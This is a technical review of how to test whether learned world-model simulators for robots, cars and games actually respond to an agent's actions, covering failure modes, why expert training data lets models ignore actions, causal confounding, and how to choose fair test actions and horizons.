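# Testing whether learned simulators respond to an agent's actions

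## What an action-conditioned simulator is and what it means for one to ignore actions

A learned simulator, or world model, is a trained model that predicts an agent's next observation from its past observations and the action it takes. Engineers use such models in place of a real robot, a real car or a hand-built physics engine, feeding in actions and studying the predicted consequences. This works only if the prediction depends on the action in the right way. A model can fail at this and still produce convincing video, because it can ignore the action and continue each scene as similar scenes usually continued in its training recordings. Most attempts to test for this failure date from 2025 and 2026 and concern simulators of robots and cars.

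### The definition, and a gripper beside a cup

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the simulator as a probability distribution:

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, such as a camera image, aₜ is the action at time t, and hₜ is the history, which contains all observations up to time t and all actions before it. The model gives a distribution rather than a single answer because the history omits some of what affects the next observation. For example, a camera image does not show how heavy or slippery a cup is. Many video models predict a block of future frames from a block of actions, but the idea is the same.

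Suppose a robot arm at a table with a cup on it is controlled by a policy, the rule or trained model an agent uses to choose its actions. The policy mistakenly closes the gripper five centimetres to the left of the cup, then lifts the arm. On a real table, the arm would come up empty and the cup would stay where it was, and a correct simulator shows the same result.

A rollout is the series of predictions a simulator produces from a series of actions. The actions can be fixed in advance, such as lower, close, lift and carry. In a closed loop, the policy instead chooses each action based on the simulator's latest prediction. Errors do more damage in this case because they can change which actions the policy chooses next. If the simulator shows empty fingers after a missed grasp, a decent policy would open the gripper and try again. If it wrongly shows the cup between the fingers, the policy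 goes on to lift and carry, and all its later actions are based on a grasp that never happened.

A simulator ignores the action completely when its prediction for a given history is the same for every action. What remains is an average over what the recorded agents did. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, write this average as

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

where T(s′ | s, a) is the true chance that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and π(a | s) is how often the recorded agents took that action there. The people who recorded the arm nearly always closed the gripper around the cup, so the average future is a lifted cup. Recordings of this kind, of skilled and mostly successful behaviour, go by the name of expert data. Closing beside the cup is an off-expert action: feasible, but one that the recorded experts would rarely or never take in that situation.

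A simulator is sometimes right to predict the same result for different actions. If a robot's gripper is a metre from a cup, opening or closing the gripper doesn't affect the cup, so the predicted cup should be the same either way.

### Kinds, origins and uses

Most robot simulators generate video, and the action is a short list of numbers. In a cube-stacking test in *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six numbers give the change in the hand's position and orientation, and a seventh controls the gripper. Driving models can need fewer. The forecaster in *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) takes two, the car's speed and its rate of turning, and predicts a map that labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *ACWM-Phys* points out that in explorable worlds, such as Genie 3 and models of the game Minecraft, actions mostly move the camera and involve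 little direct interaction with objects. A user can therefore spend a long time in such a world without learning whether anything in it responds to touch.

Other simulators do not need to generate images. An encoder compresses the history into a vector zₜ, and the model predicts the next vector, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ). Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), for example, learn by predicting such vectors without reconstructing pixels. Compressing the history does not prevent a model from ignoring actions. *AnyGoal* found that both JEPA and video models generalised poorly to unfamiliar pairings of situation and action, and *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that a common training target for JEPA models can be met without using the action input.

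Language models can do the same job for text. The model reads the transcript of a session and the agent's latest command, then writes what the terminal, website or customer would have sent back. Zhu attributes this ability to the training text, which is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict the next word also implicitly learns to predict what actions lead to.

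The current use of the term goes back largely to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a level of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs, trained a model to predict the next compressed frame from the action, and then trained an agent entirely inside that model. In the real game, the agent survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that counted as solving the level. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for recorded actions. Its 11-billion-parameter model learned a set of eight actions from unlabelled internet videos of platform games, and a player could then use those actions to control a new scene frame by frame.

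*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) lists four uses for learned simulators in robotics: generating training data, standing in for the environment in reinforcement learning, evaluating policies, and planning. They are attractive partly because trials on real robots are expensive in hardware and labour, and partly because physics engines handle cloth and other soft objects badly. In policy evaluation, engineers use the simulator's output to judge whether a policy succeeds or is safe. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) describes this as an inversion of ordinary safety testing, because engineers normally judge an untrusted policy in a simulator they have checked against physics, whereas a learned simulator is itself an unchecked product of training. If the simulator merely continues expert behaviour regardless of the policy's actions,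 the evaluation credits a clumsy policy with the experts' skill.

### Four different faults

"Ignoring the action" covers several faults, and a test that detects one can miss another. It helps to imagine giving the simulator the same starting image with two different commands, "close around the cup" and "close beside the cup", and comparing the resulting videos.

With *no response*, the videos are the same even when the actions differ. A model may have this fault only in some situations. In Push-T, a simulated task, the agent must push a T-shaped block onto a target, so experts who are far from the block move towards it. Nam and colleagues varied the action input of a model trained on data from such experts and found that its predictions changed less in situations where the experts mostly acted the same way. The model then did poorly on Avoid-T, a variant in which the agent must avoid the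 block, although this takes only ordinary movement in the plane. Action sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when only the action input changes, whether or not the change is correct.

A model that gives a *wrong response* to actions can still pass a test that only checks whether different actions produce different videos. The gripper may close only halfway, for example, or drift right on a command to move left. Such a model lacks action following, a close match between the predicted motion and the motion that the action would really produce. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, show how ordinary accuracy can hide this. They retrained only the dynamics predictor of an existing world model, once on expert demonstrations and once on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, with 100,000 interactions each. On ordinary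 trajectories, the two versions predicted the state about equally well. When the action was changed slightly, the version trained with noise predicted the resulting change about 16% more accurately in a cube-pushing task and about 48% more accurately in a peg-insertion task. The evidence covers only two simulated tasks, but the comparison is well controlled because the two versions differed only in their training data.

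In an *unreactive world*, the agent's own body moves correctly and nothing else does. Move the misplaced grasp a little closer, so that one finger strikes the cup. A real cup slides or tips over; the predicted cup stands still while the finger presses into it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, measured this on simulated grasps that they had shifted, rotated or mistimed. They tracked points on the gripper and on the object, and compared each model with a baseline that simply repeats the first frame. The average errors for NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano, before any further training, were these:

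| Tracked points | Repeated first frame | Cosmos3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 9.47 | 5.87 |
| Object | 9.38 | 9.07 |

Cosmos3 Nano removes 38% of the frozen-picture baseline's error for the gripper but only 3% for the object, so a test that measured only the arm would make the model seem fairly responsive. By the last frame, its object error is slightly higher than the baseline's (14.65 against 14.42). On objects, the best of the five pretrained models in the comparison beat the baseline by 10.4%, and two did worse than the baseline.

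A *false success* is the most dangerous of the four for anyone who relies on the simulator to judge whether an action works. For example, the gripper closes beside the cup, but the simulator shows the cup rising with it. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "optimism bias" for the tendency to predict a good outcome for actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or releasing too early, and reports that it is widespread among the 12 model configurations tested. Expert data is usually the suspected cause, but false success can arise without it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a simulator of Doom on data from random play. When they turned its randomness almost off, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Agents trained in this version scored an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the simulator but 193 in the real game, where random play scores 210.

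The faults overlap. A simulator trained on expert data that does not respond to actions at all will also show false successes, because it repeats a successful future. But a simulator can also respond to actions and still show a false success, for example by moving the gripper to the wrong place exactly as commanded and then showing it lift the cup anyway.

### What visual quality scores can and cannot detect

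Developers usually report how good the generated video looks. Four scores are standard, and *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) covers all of them:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel error against a reference frame: 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error and MAX the largest possible pixel value. Higher is better.
- SSIM (structural similarity index measure) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of a frame with those of the reference. Higher is better.
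- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how far apart the two frames are in the internal features of a trained image network. Lower is better.
- FVD (Fréchet video distance) compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones, using features that reflect motion as well as appearance. Lower is better.

These scores are useful because a policy that acts on camera images needs images it can read. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) notes that a model that responds correctly to actions but generates implausible scenes will still mislead such a policy. Oefinger and colleagues therefore treat visual quality as a minimum requirement, not as evidence for any further claim.

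Suppose developers compute the scores on expert recordings, and in every gripper clip the recorded action is to close around the cup and the cup then rises. A simulator that obeys the action predicts a rising cup, but so does one that ignores the action and predicts what usually happens. No score computed on those clips can distinguish the two. FVD also compares sets of videos, so it doesn't check whether each video matches the action that produced it.

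Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo measured this for driving by training the same network with and without the action input and scoring both on how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. On the BDD100K driving dataset, 0.6 seconds ahead, the network without the action scored 45.0 and the best version with it scored 45.6. A developer who saw only the second figure could not tell whether the action mattered. When the researchers gave the second network an action from a different drive, its score fell by 7 points, which shows that it depended on the action far more than the small gap on recorded drives suggested.

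Computing the same scores on off-expert actions, with the true outcome as the reference, helps less than one might expect. On the test clips in *Beyond the Happy Path*, which include many failed grasps with known outcomes, a prediction that repeats the first frame, and so ignores the action, reached a PSNR of 21.45 and an SSIM of 0.761. It beat three of the five pretrained models on PSNR and four of the five on SSIM. The table, wall and background fill most of the image, while the cup and the fingertips that decide the outcome cover few pixels.

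Visual scores and action following can even move in opposite directions. Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better visual quality followed actions less well, though a comparison of two models shows only that this can happen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*. When they added off-expert actions to a robot simulator's training data, the error in the arm's path fell by 35%, but PSNR worsened from 21.23 to 20.66. LPIPS and FVD improved, however, and when they gave six other simulators broader training data, all four visual scores and the accuracy of the arm's path improved in every one.

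When the test clips show only expert actions, visual quality metrics cannot distinguish a model that follows actions from one that generates plausible successes. Yang and colleagues make this claim about clips in general, which is too strong. Chen and colleagues scored their videos against the true outcomes of both expert and off-expert actions, and there the visual scores helped somewhat to distinguish the two kinds of model. Off-expert clips are scarce because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and their collectors often filter out failures.

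## Why training on recorded behaviour lets a simulator ignore actions

A recording shows only what followed the expert's action, not what would have followed a different action at the same moment. In situations where experts nearly always act the same way, a model can fit the recordings just as well by learning what usually happens next as by learning what the action does.

### A predictor with no error and no use for the action

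Nam and colleagues give the argument in its simplest form in an appendix to *AnyGoal*. Suppose the world is deterministic, so that action a in state s always leads to the next state T*(s, a), and suppose the expert always takes the action π(s). Every recorded transition then starts from a pair (s, π(s)). Now take the predictor

T̂(s, a) = T*(s, π(s))

which works out the expert's action from the state and discards the action it receives. Its error on the recordings is zero, and so is the error of the true dynamics T*. The training loss cannot separate the two. More recordings of the same expert don't help, because they only add points at which the two predictors agree.

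Real experts vary their actions a little, and their recordings, with the action left out, show the average T^π(s′ | s) defined in the previous section. If the expert nearly always takes one action a* in state s, this average is almost the same as T(s′ | s, a*), so a model that predicts the average does almost as well as one that uses the action. If the expert takes many different actions there, the average mixes different outcomes, and ignoring the action makes the model's predictions worse. Even a perfect fit to the recordings doesn't establish what happens after actions the expert never takes. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that the recordings determine the outcome distribution for an action only where the recorded policy gives that action nonzero probability.

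Training on recorded behaviour allows a simulator to ignore actions but does not guarantee that it will, because the simulator may apply what it learned in one situation to another. For example, the motion of a robot hand in free space depends on the command and the hand's current pose but not on where the cup stands, so a model that has seen the hand move left in one situation could predict the same movement in another. According to Nam and colleagues, a new pairing of state and action is harmless if each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, the model has learned that dependence correctly, and the training data cover those few inputs together. This condition is harder to meet when the hand touches the cup, because the cup's motion depends jointly on the fingers' position, their opening and the cup's pose, and expert data contain few of the combinations that lead to failure.

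### What the action is worth to the training loss

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Without the action, the lowest average loss a model can reach is the entropy H(S′ | S), the uncertainty about the next state given the current one. With the action, it is H(S′ | S, A). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(S′; A | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

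Compared with the best model that ignores the action, a simulator that uses it can lower its expected log loss by at most H(A | S) − H(A | S, S′), where S is the state, A is the expert's action and S′ is the next state. For a finite set of actions, this difference cannot exceed H(A | S), the uncertainty about the expert's action once the state is known, so it is zero when the state determines the action.

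In a toy example, an agent on a line moves from s to s + a, and the expert picks a = +1 with probability 0.98 and a = −1 otherwise. The best prediction that ignores the action is s + 0.96, with a mean squared error of 0.98 × 0.04² + 0.02 × 1.96² = 0.0784. A model that uses the action has zero error. The table shows how the error from ignoring the action changes with the expert's consistency.

| Share of +1 in the data | Mean squared error from ignoring the action | Log loss saved by reading it (bits) | Squared error of the action-ignoring model on a command of −1 |
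|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 3.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.0784 | 0.14 | 3.84 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

As the expert becomes more consistent, training penalises the fault less, while the error on the rare action grows.

The last row also shows how a model can end up responding only partly to actions. If the formula s′ = s + w·a + b is fitted to an expert who always picks +1, any w and b with w + b = 1 fit perfectly. Plain gradient descent starting from w = b = 0 raises both equally and stops at w = b = ½. Given an action of −1, this model predicts that the agent stays where it is.

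In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) score a trained model by the gap between its prediction error when it receives the action and its error when its predictions are averaged over the actions the policy might take. They prove that this score cannot exceed the mutual information, I(S′; A | S). They conclude that expert data set a ceiling that no increase in model capacity can lift, but the theorem supports this only for data like the model's training data, because it uses the same states and policy for both the score and the mutual information. A model that generalises well could still score higher on a more varied set of test actions.

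Their experiments still support the practical conclusion. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, they tested simulators on episodes run by a weak imitation policy and measured how much of the pusher's true image area the prediction covered. Coverage was 0.267 after training on 3,000 expert demonstrations and 0.275 after training on 300,000, a difference within the error margins. Adding 500 episodes to the original 3,000, collected to make the effects of actions more informative, raised coverage to 0.485. The extra expert data helped more with the block, raising its coverage from 0.322 to 0.400. Bateman and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.979 between their score and overall accuracy in Four Rooms, a small navigation task. However, the score and accuracy both describe the trained model, so the correlation does little to show whether the data were the cause.

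### Past motion that gives the action away

In practice, the "state" is everything the model receives apart from the action, which usually includes several past frames. A longer history can only reduce the average uncertainty about the expert's next action. An arm that has moved left for ten frames will almost always move left in the eleventh, so the model can predict the next frame by continuing the motion, without using the action.

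Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2025) observed in *Astra* that a longer history made generated video more consistent but less responsive to actions. They call this "visual inertia" and blame the smooth motion that dominates real recordings. They train their model on past frames partly obscured by noise, which makes the history less useful as a substitute for the action. When they trained it on clean past frames instead, the score that human raters gave for following camera commands fell from 0.669 to 0.359, while image quality (0.747 to 0.739) and smoothness of motion (0.989 to 0.979) barely changed. The test set was small, with 20 clips from each of five datasets, but a loss of nearly half the score is hard to put down to chance. The comparison changed how clear the history was rather than how long.

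Simulators such as Genie learn their set of actions from unlabelled video. Training rewards any action code that helps predict the next frame, so a learned "action" may partly encode how the background is about to change. A real command that a user later supplies lacks that extra information. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports that reducing this bias improved action following in models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters.

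### Hidden information behind the expert's choice

Experts often act on information that the simulator doesn't receive. A person steering a robot arm may lift quickly after feeling that the grip is firm, and a driver may brake for a cyclist outside the camera's view. The recorded action is then evidence about the hidden fact, and a model trained to predict well will use that evidence.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that sees only the choice and the result learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. If a policy that knows nothing then picks a box, the model predicts a prize with certainty, but the true chance is one half. With θ for the prize's location, a for the choice and o for the result,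 the model has learned

p(o | a) = Σ_θ p(o | θ, a) p(θ | a)

and the correct calculation is

p(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ p(o | θ, a) p(θ)

The notation do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, without regard to θ. This second kind of prediction, called interventional, describes what would follow from a given history if someone made the agent take a given action. The two formulas differ only in the last factor, because an informed expert's choice reveals something about θ, unlike an uninformed policy's. Ortega and colleagues mainly study models that treat their own generated actions as evidence, which they call self-delusion. A simulator trained on the expert's records makes the same mistake by treating an uninformed policy's actions as evidence about θ.

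The error can also mislead a planner. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal chance. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The recorded agent could see the bear, so it mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. A model that receives the agent's actions but not which bear it saw learns that "visit the forest, then hug" earns close to 1. Hugging whichever bear appears actually earns an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If staying at home earns 0.6, a planner that relies on the model chooses the forest, where even hugging only teddies and running from every grizzly earns an average of just 0.5.

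This model's prediction changes sharply between hugging and running, so it would pass a test of action sensitivity while being wrong about what hugging does. More data of the same kind would not correct the error. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an environment with a hidden state and constructs a second one that would produce exactly the same recordings but respond differently to interventions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) sets out when a learned transition can count as interventional. The main conditions are that every action of interest has some probability in every situation and that no unmeasured factor influences both action and outcome. Recordings of experts violate the first condition when the experts' behaviour is narrow, and the second when they act on knowledge missing from the recordings.

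It is unclear how much private knowledge matters for robot and driving simulators. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. A good view of a table, for instance, reveals most of what the robot's operator knew. Demonstrations so far use worked examples and small environments, such as a miniature Pac-Man. The problem is most likely to occur when the operator relied on force, touch or something outside the frame.

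### Pretrained expectations, static backgrounds and weak action inputs

Many simulators start as general video generators, trained to continue scenes from an image or a text description, so they strongly favour some continuations from the outset. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the simulator's output behaves like a product of two terms: how likely a future is given the opening image, and how well it agrees with the action. If the image alone favours a successful grasp by 99 to 1 and the action favours failure by 10 to 1, the product still favours success by about 10 to 1.

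Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Most of the Way There*, measured how far such expectations go without any action. They adapted MiniMax H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters, to two robots, and scored its predictions against videos of the real executions. These are the results for one robot, the AgiBot G2, and the average over all five groups of test clips:

| Model | Human operator in control | Robot policy in control | Average of five groups |
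|---|---|---|---|
| Original video generator | 26.37 | 30.41 | 24.49 |
| Tuned on robot video, no actions | 45.08 | 37.99 | 38.65 |
| Tuned on robot video with actions | 61.59 | 64.37 | 52.69 |

On average, half of the improvement came from tuning the model without actions. This tuning gained 19 points on human-operated clips but only 8 on clips controlled by a policy. Adding the actions gained a further 17 points on the human-operated clips and 26 on the policy-controlled ones. This pattern fits a model that could guess much of what a human operator would do but needed the policy's actions as input. However, the tasks in the two groups may also differ, and there were only 47 test episodes.

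The loss function adds to the problem. Video models divide a clip into small patches and usually average the squared error over all of them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAER* that static background dominates this average. If the agent in the toy case filled 2% of the patches, the penalty for ignoring its action would fall from 0.0784 to about 0.0016. *CAER* also shows that training can stall while the error around the contact could still be reduced, because the adjustments that would reduce it and those that would improve the background cancel out. The evidence is indirect. Models trained with more weight on the patches that respond to the action did better than models trained with uniform weights.

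A diffusion model removes noise gradually, settling layout and motion while the noise is still strong and refining appearance later. Wang and colleagues shifted training towards the high-noise steps and raised the average score from 52.69 to 61.15 without changing how actions entered the model. How actions entered mattered less. Separate action tokens helped under the original training schedule but brought no consistent gain after the shift, and a drawn trajectory brought no consistent gain either.

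Their robots' actions take 30 numbers, most of which describe the position and orientation of two hands. The route may matter more when an action has many small parts. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied human hand movements described by 57 numbers, in which finger movements can be about 100,000 times smaller than those of the wrist and head. Many simulators compress the whole action into a single vector, where the large movements obscure the small ones. A standard network of this kind learned well from 6-number gripper actions, but it learned more slowly from the 57-number actions and reached a higher final loss. Finger movements are also harder to predict, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression. Yuan and colleagues argue that rescaling the numbers is not enough, because the network still mixes wrist, fingers and head before it relates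 any of them to the image. A simulator with this weakness could follow the arm closely but miss a finger releasing its grip.

### A check to run on the training data first

Anyone with access to the training data can look for the basic weakness before testing a simulator by training a small model to predict the recorded action from the simulator's other inputs, which are the same number of past frames and the text instruction if there is one. The small model should be scored on whole held-out episodes, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *PRISM* (2026), a planning method, includes a network that could serve as a template. The network has two hidden layers and about half a million parameters, takes a simulator's frozen image features as input, and outputs a mean and a spread for each component of the upcoming actions. *PRISM* also gives its network the goal, which should be included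 in this check only if the simulator receives it too.

Dividing the predicted spread of an action component by its spread over the whole dataset shows how much freedom the situation left the expert. A ratio of 0.05 means that the situation confines the action to about a twentieth of its usual range. Sorting situations by this ratio identifies those in which the action is nearly fixed, which are the first places to look for a simulator that ignores it. In the grasping example, the action should vary somewhat during the approach to the cup and very little at the moment of closing. No cut-off has a theoretical basis, so the ranking is more useful than a label of "fixed" or "free" for each situation.

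Summarising recorded actions by a single mean and spread can mislead. If experts pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, the fitted curve is wide and centred on the obstacle, where nobody went. A model that can represent several peaks avoids this. Squared error on the action is also not enough to judge the fit. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) gives a case in which two representations predict the same average action, with the same squared error, although one carries more information about the action.

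Varied actions also teach a simulator nothing if they all have the same effect. To estimate I(S′; A | S) itself, one can train a second model, q(a | s, s′), which infers the action from the states before and after it, and average

log q(a | s, s′) − log π̂(a | s)

over held-out data, where π̂ is the first model's estimate of the expert's policy. Bateman and colleagues use this difference to decide which new data to collect. In the toy case the next position reveals the action completely, so the first term is zero and the average comes to 0.14 bits, as in the table.

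*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a ratio for each action a tester plans to try, which is the action's probability under an even choice among the candidates divided by its probability under the recorded policy. For the toy expert, this is 0.5/0.02 = 25 for a step of −1 and about 0.5 for a step of +1. Where the true positions of the robot and objects are available, Nam and colleagues estimate the joint density of state and action and set a threshold that 99% of the training points exceed. Test points below the threshold are rare combinations, even if the state and the action are each familiar.

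The check can fail when operators know something the data does not record. In the two-box example, the expert's choices look random to someone who sees only the choices and results. This seems like ideal variety, yet the model's prediction is wrong for half of all uninformed choices. The spread of the actions does not reveal the problem, but the people who collected the data can say what the operators could see and feel. Where it is safe, they can also record some episodes with randomly chosen actions.

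## Choosing what to claim and which actions to try

Showing that a simulator responds to actions takes less evidence than showing that it responds correctly, so it helps to decide which claim to make before choosing the test actions.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction changes when the action changes | Several predictions from one history | Computing time |
| The prediction changes correctly | The true motion after the same action from the same start | A physics engine with exact resets, or new robot recordings |
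| The model gets good and bad outcomes right | True outcomes, with many failures among them | The same, plus failed attempts and outcome labels |
| In this recorded episode, another action would have led to a different result | A rerun that also keeps the hidden conditions, such as the cup's weight | Exact control of everything that affected the episode, which real robots rarely allow |

Trying several actions from the same starting state requires exact resets, which largely limits this method to physics simulators, as Gaggar and colleagues concede for their own test. With real robots, testers can instead record what a robot did, including its failures, and feed the same actions to the learned simulator. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *WorldOracle* with 335 episodes of fruit picking, towel hanging, pouring and drawer pulling. A human controlled the robot in 275 of these episodes,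 which last about two minutes each, or roughly nine hours in total. About 40% of the attempts in them fail, and human annotators had to mark where each attempt ended.

Human judges are an easier source of outcome labels. For *DreamTrue* (2026), three people each checked 960 videos, from 160 test conditions and six models, for faults in the robot, the object and their interaction. Although judges can spot a cup that rises untouched, they can't tell from a video whether a nudged cup would really have tipped over.

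A claim also needs a scope, because a model can respond to actions in some situations and not in others. "Follows actions" is too vague to test, but a test could disprove a more specific claim such as "predicts the hand's path to within a centimetre, for sideways shifts of up to 5 cm, over 32 steps".

### Six kinds of test action

Five of the six kinds below come from WorldEcho, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues. It has 1,750 action sequences across 50 simulated tasks, and a physics simulator supplies the true result of each sequence.

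*Recorded expert actions* are the baseline. If a simulator does badly on these, the cause may be poor video or a faulty action input, and its scores on other actions are hard to interpret. A good score is weak evidence that the simulator responds to actions, since a model that ignores them can also score well.

*Small perturbations* change a recorded action slightly. The scene and most of the movement stay familiar, so an error is easy to trace to the altered part. But the true effect may be tiny, and the outcome often stays the same.

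*Transplanted actions* are expert actions replayed from a different starting state. For example, if the expert picked up a cup and the cup is now somewhere else, the replayed movement is still smooth and skilled, but the gripper closes on air. This makes transplanted actions a good test for a simulator that has learned to show the cup rising whenever the gripper closes.

*Actions from the policy to be evaluated* show how well the simulator will work in its intended use. Duan and colleagues ran a policy on a real robot for 60 episodes and found hesitation, jitter and corrections in its actions. The test set should also include some actions the policy chose inside the simulator, because there it reacts to generated images and may choose differently.

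*Random feasible actions* cover the widest range, but a randomly moving arm seldom touches anything, so they mainly test whether the arm moves as commanded. A small, evenly spread set can replace some of them. In the block-pushing task Push-T, Nam and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of planar movements. A grid doesn't work directly for a robot arm with five motor commands, because equal changes in the commands do not move the hand equal distances. For that arm, they repeated each candidate action for five steps from a typical state, measured where the hand ended up, and kept nine actions whose end points formed a nearly even grid.

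The sixth kind is the *zero action*. *ActSWM* (Gan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) started from 32 frames of Minecraft play and predicted the next 32 steps twice, once with the recorded actions and once with zeros. Giving an existing model a longer history and training it on multi-step predictions improved its accuracy on recorded play, but its two predicted futures remained almost indistinguishable. The paper's own model separated them about 380 times as much as the strongest alternative. However, its training penalised similarity between these two futures, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model responds to other actions. Test actions are most informative when the training objective did not use them.

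The tester should work out which command holds the agent still and use that one, because a row of zeros may not mean "do nothing". In Chen and colleagues' encoding, a gripper value of zero means closed. Where engineers have rescaled the inputs to have a mean of zero, zeros stand for the average action. In a driving model that takes speed and rate of turning, zeros stop the car.

### Keeping the test fair

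A test should not penalize a simulator for mishandling an impossible command, such as a dead stop from motorway speed or a hand position beyond the arm's reach. Chen and colleagues therefore filter all their off-expert actions for feasibility before replaying them. For a robot arm, a sensible filter checks joint limits, speed limits and reach. It must not remove actions just because they fail. Closing the hand beside the cup is feasible, and removing such actions would leave only the successes that a model that ignores actions predicts anyway.

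Nam and colleagues also check that actions for the five-command arm are familiar. They keep an action only if its distance to its 20 nearest neighbours in the recorded data is below the 95th percentile for held-out recorded actions. This is stricter than checking feasibility, because a robot can carry out many commands that nobody recorded.

The action's true effect must also be visible in the images. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, copied the full state of a small physics simulator of soft objects and replaced the recorded action with one from another episode. After one step, the particles had always moved, but the two images were identical in 41.5% of 3,000 comparisons, so even a perfect image predictor would have shown no difference. When the average action replaced the recorded one, 57.9% were identical.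 Invisible effects were only part of the problem, because the learned model still responded far too weakly in the third of the non-identical pairs with the largest visible differences.

Another source of unfairness is a test that presents unfamiliar objects or positions along with the new action. A failure might then come from the model's vision rather than its use of the action. AnyGoal, Nam and colleagues' benchmark, avoids this by requiring each part of the test data, such as the hand's position, the block's angle or the action, to be familiar by itself. Each part has to pass three checks against the training data:

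- **Range.** At least 99% of test points lie between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. (The paper's main text asks for all of them.) Angles skip this check, because where a circle of values begins is arbitrary.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** This is the distance from the training mean, adjusted for how the training data spread and correlate: d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), with μ the mean and Σ the covariance. At least 95% of test points must be closer than the 99th percentile of the training points.
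- **Density.** A smoothed histogram estimates how common each value is in training. At least 95% of test points must reach the density that 99% of the training points reach.

Of the three checks, only the density check detects gaps in the middle of the training data, such as the one left when experts pass an obstacle on either side.

All eight AnyGoal tasks pass. But the joint density of state and action should be low for many of the test points, because the tester wants familiar states and actions in rare combinations.

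The joint density estimate covers 4 numbers in the simplest task and 33 in the peg-insertion task, and density estimates in 33 dimensions are unreliable. The threshold for a rare combination also comes from the same points as the density estimate, which makes training points look more typical than new ones. Scoring held-out expert recordings in the same way would reveal this problem. If many of them also count as rare, the threshold is too strict.

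An image can also be unfamiliar even when each of its parts is familiar, for example if the hand is on a side of the block where no expert put it. Nam and colleagues address this by also testing models that receive the true positions instead of images. A simpler precaution is to take every starting image from held-out expert recordings and change only the actions, although later frames may still become unfamiliar.

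*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends comparing simulators by giving every model the same history and set of actions, and by using perturbations that other testers can repeat exactly.

### How large a change, and how far ahead

Gaggar and colleagues tried four perturbation sizes and six horizons (numbers of steps ahead). From each state, they perturbed only the first action, in eight random directions. Their score divides the error in the predicted change by the size of the true change, so a perfect model scores 0 and a model that ignores the perturbation scores 1.

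Size made little difference in most cases. Five steps ahead in the cube-pushing task, the model trained on expert data scored 0.73 for the smallest perturbation and 0.69 for one ten times as large. The horizon mattered much more, as these scores for one perturbation size (0.2) in the same task show:

| Steps ahead | Trained on expert data | Trained with noise in the actions | Reference: perfect dynamics |
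|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

The model trained with noise is better at three and five steps and worse at one and ten, so a tester who picked a single horizon could have concluded that either model was better. This is partly because positions have to be read out of the model's internal vector, and the readout is too coarse for the small effect of a single step. Even perfect dynamics would score 0.58 at one step, as the last column shows. In peg insertion, the model trained with noise did better at every horizon, but at ten steps both models did worse than one that ignored the alteration.

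It is therefore better to report several horizons, including one long enough for the outcome to appear, which for a grasp means until the arm has lifted. The altered command should also usually last more than one step, because the effect of a brief change can fade. In Subramanian's simulator, the speed from a single push fell to 16% of its first-step value by the fifth step.

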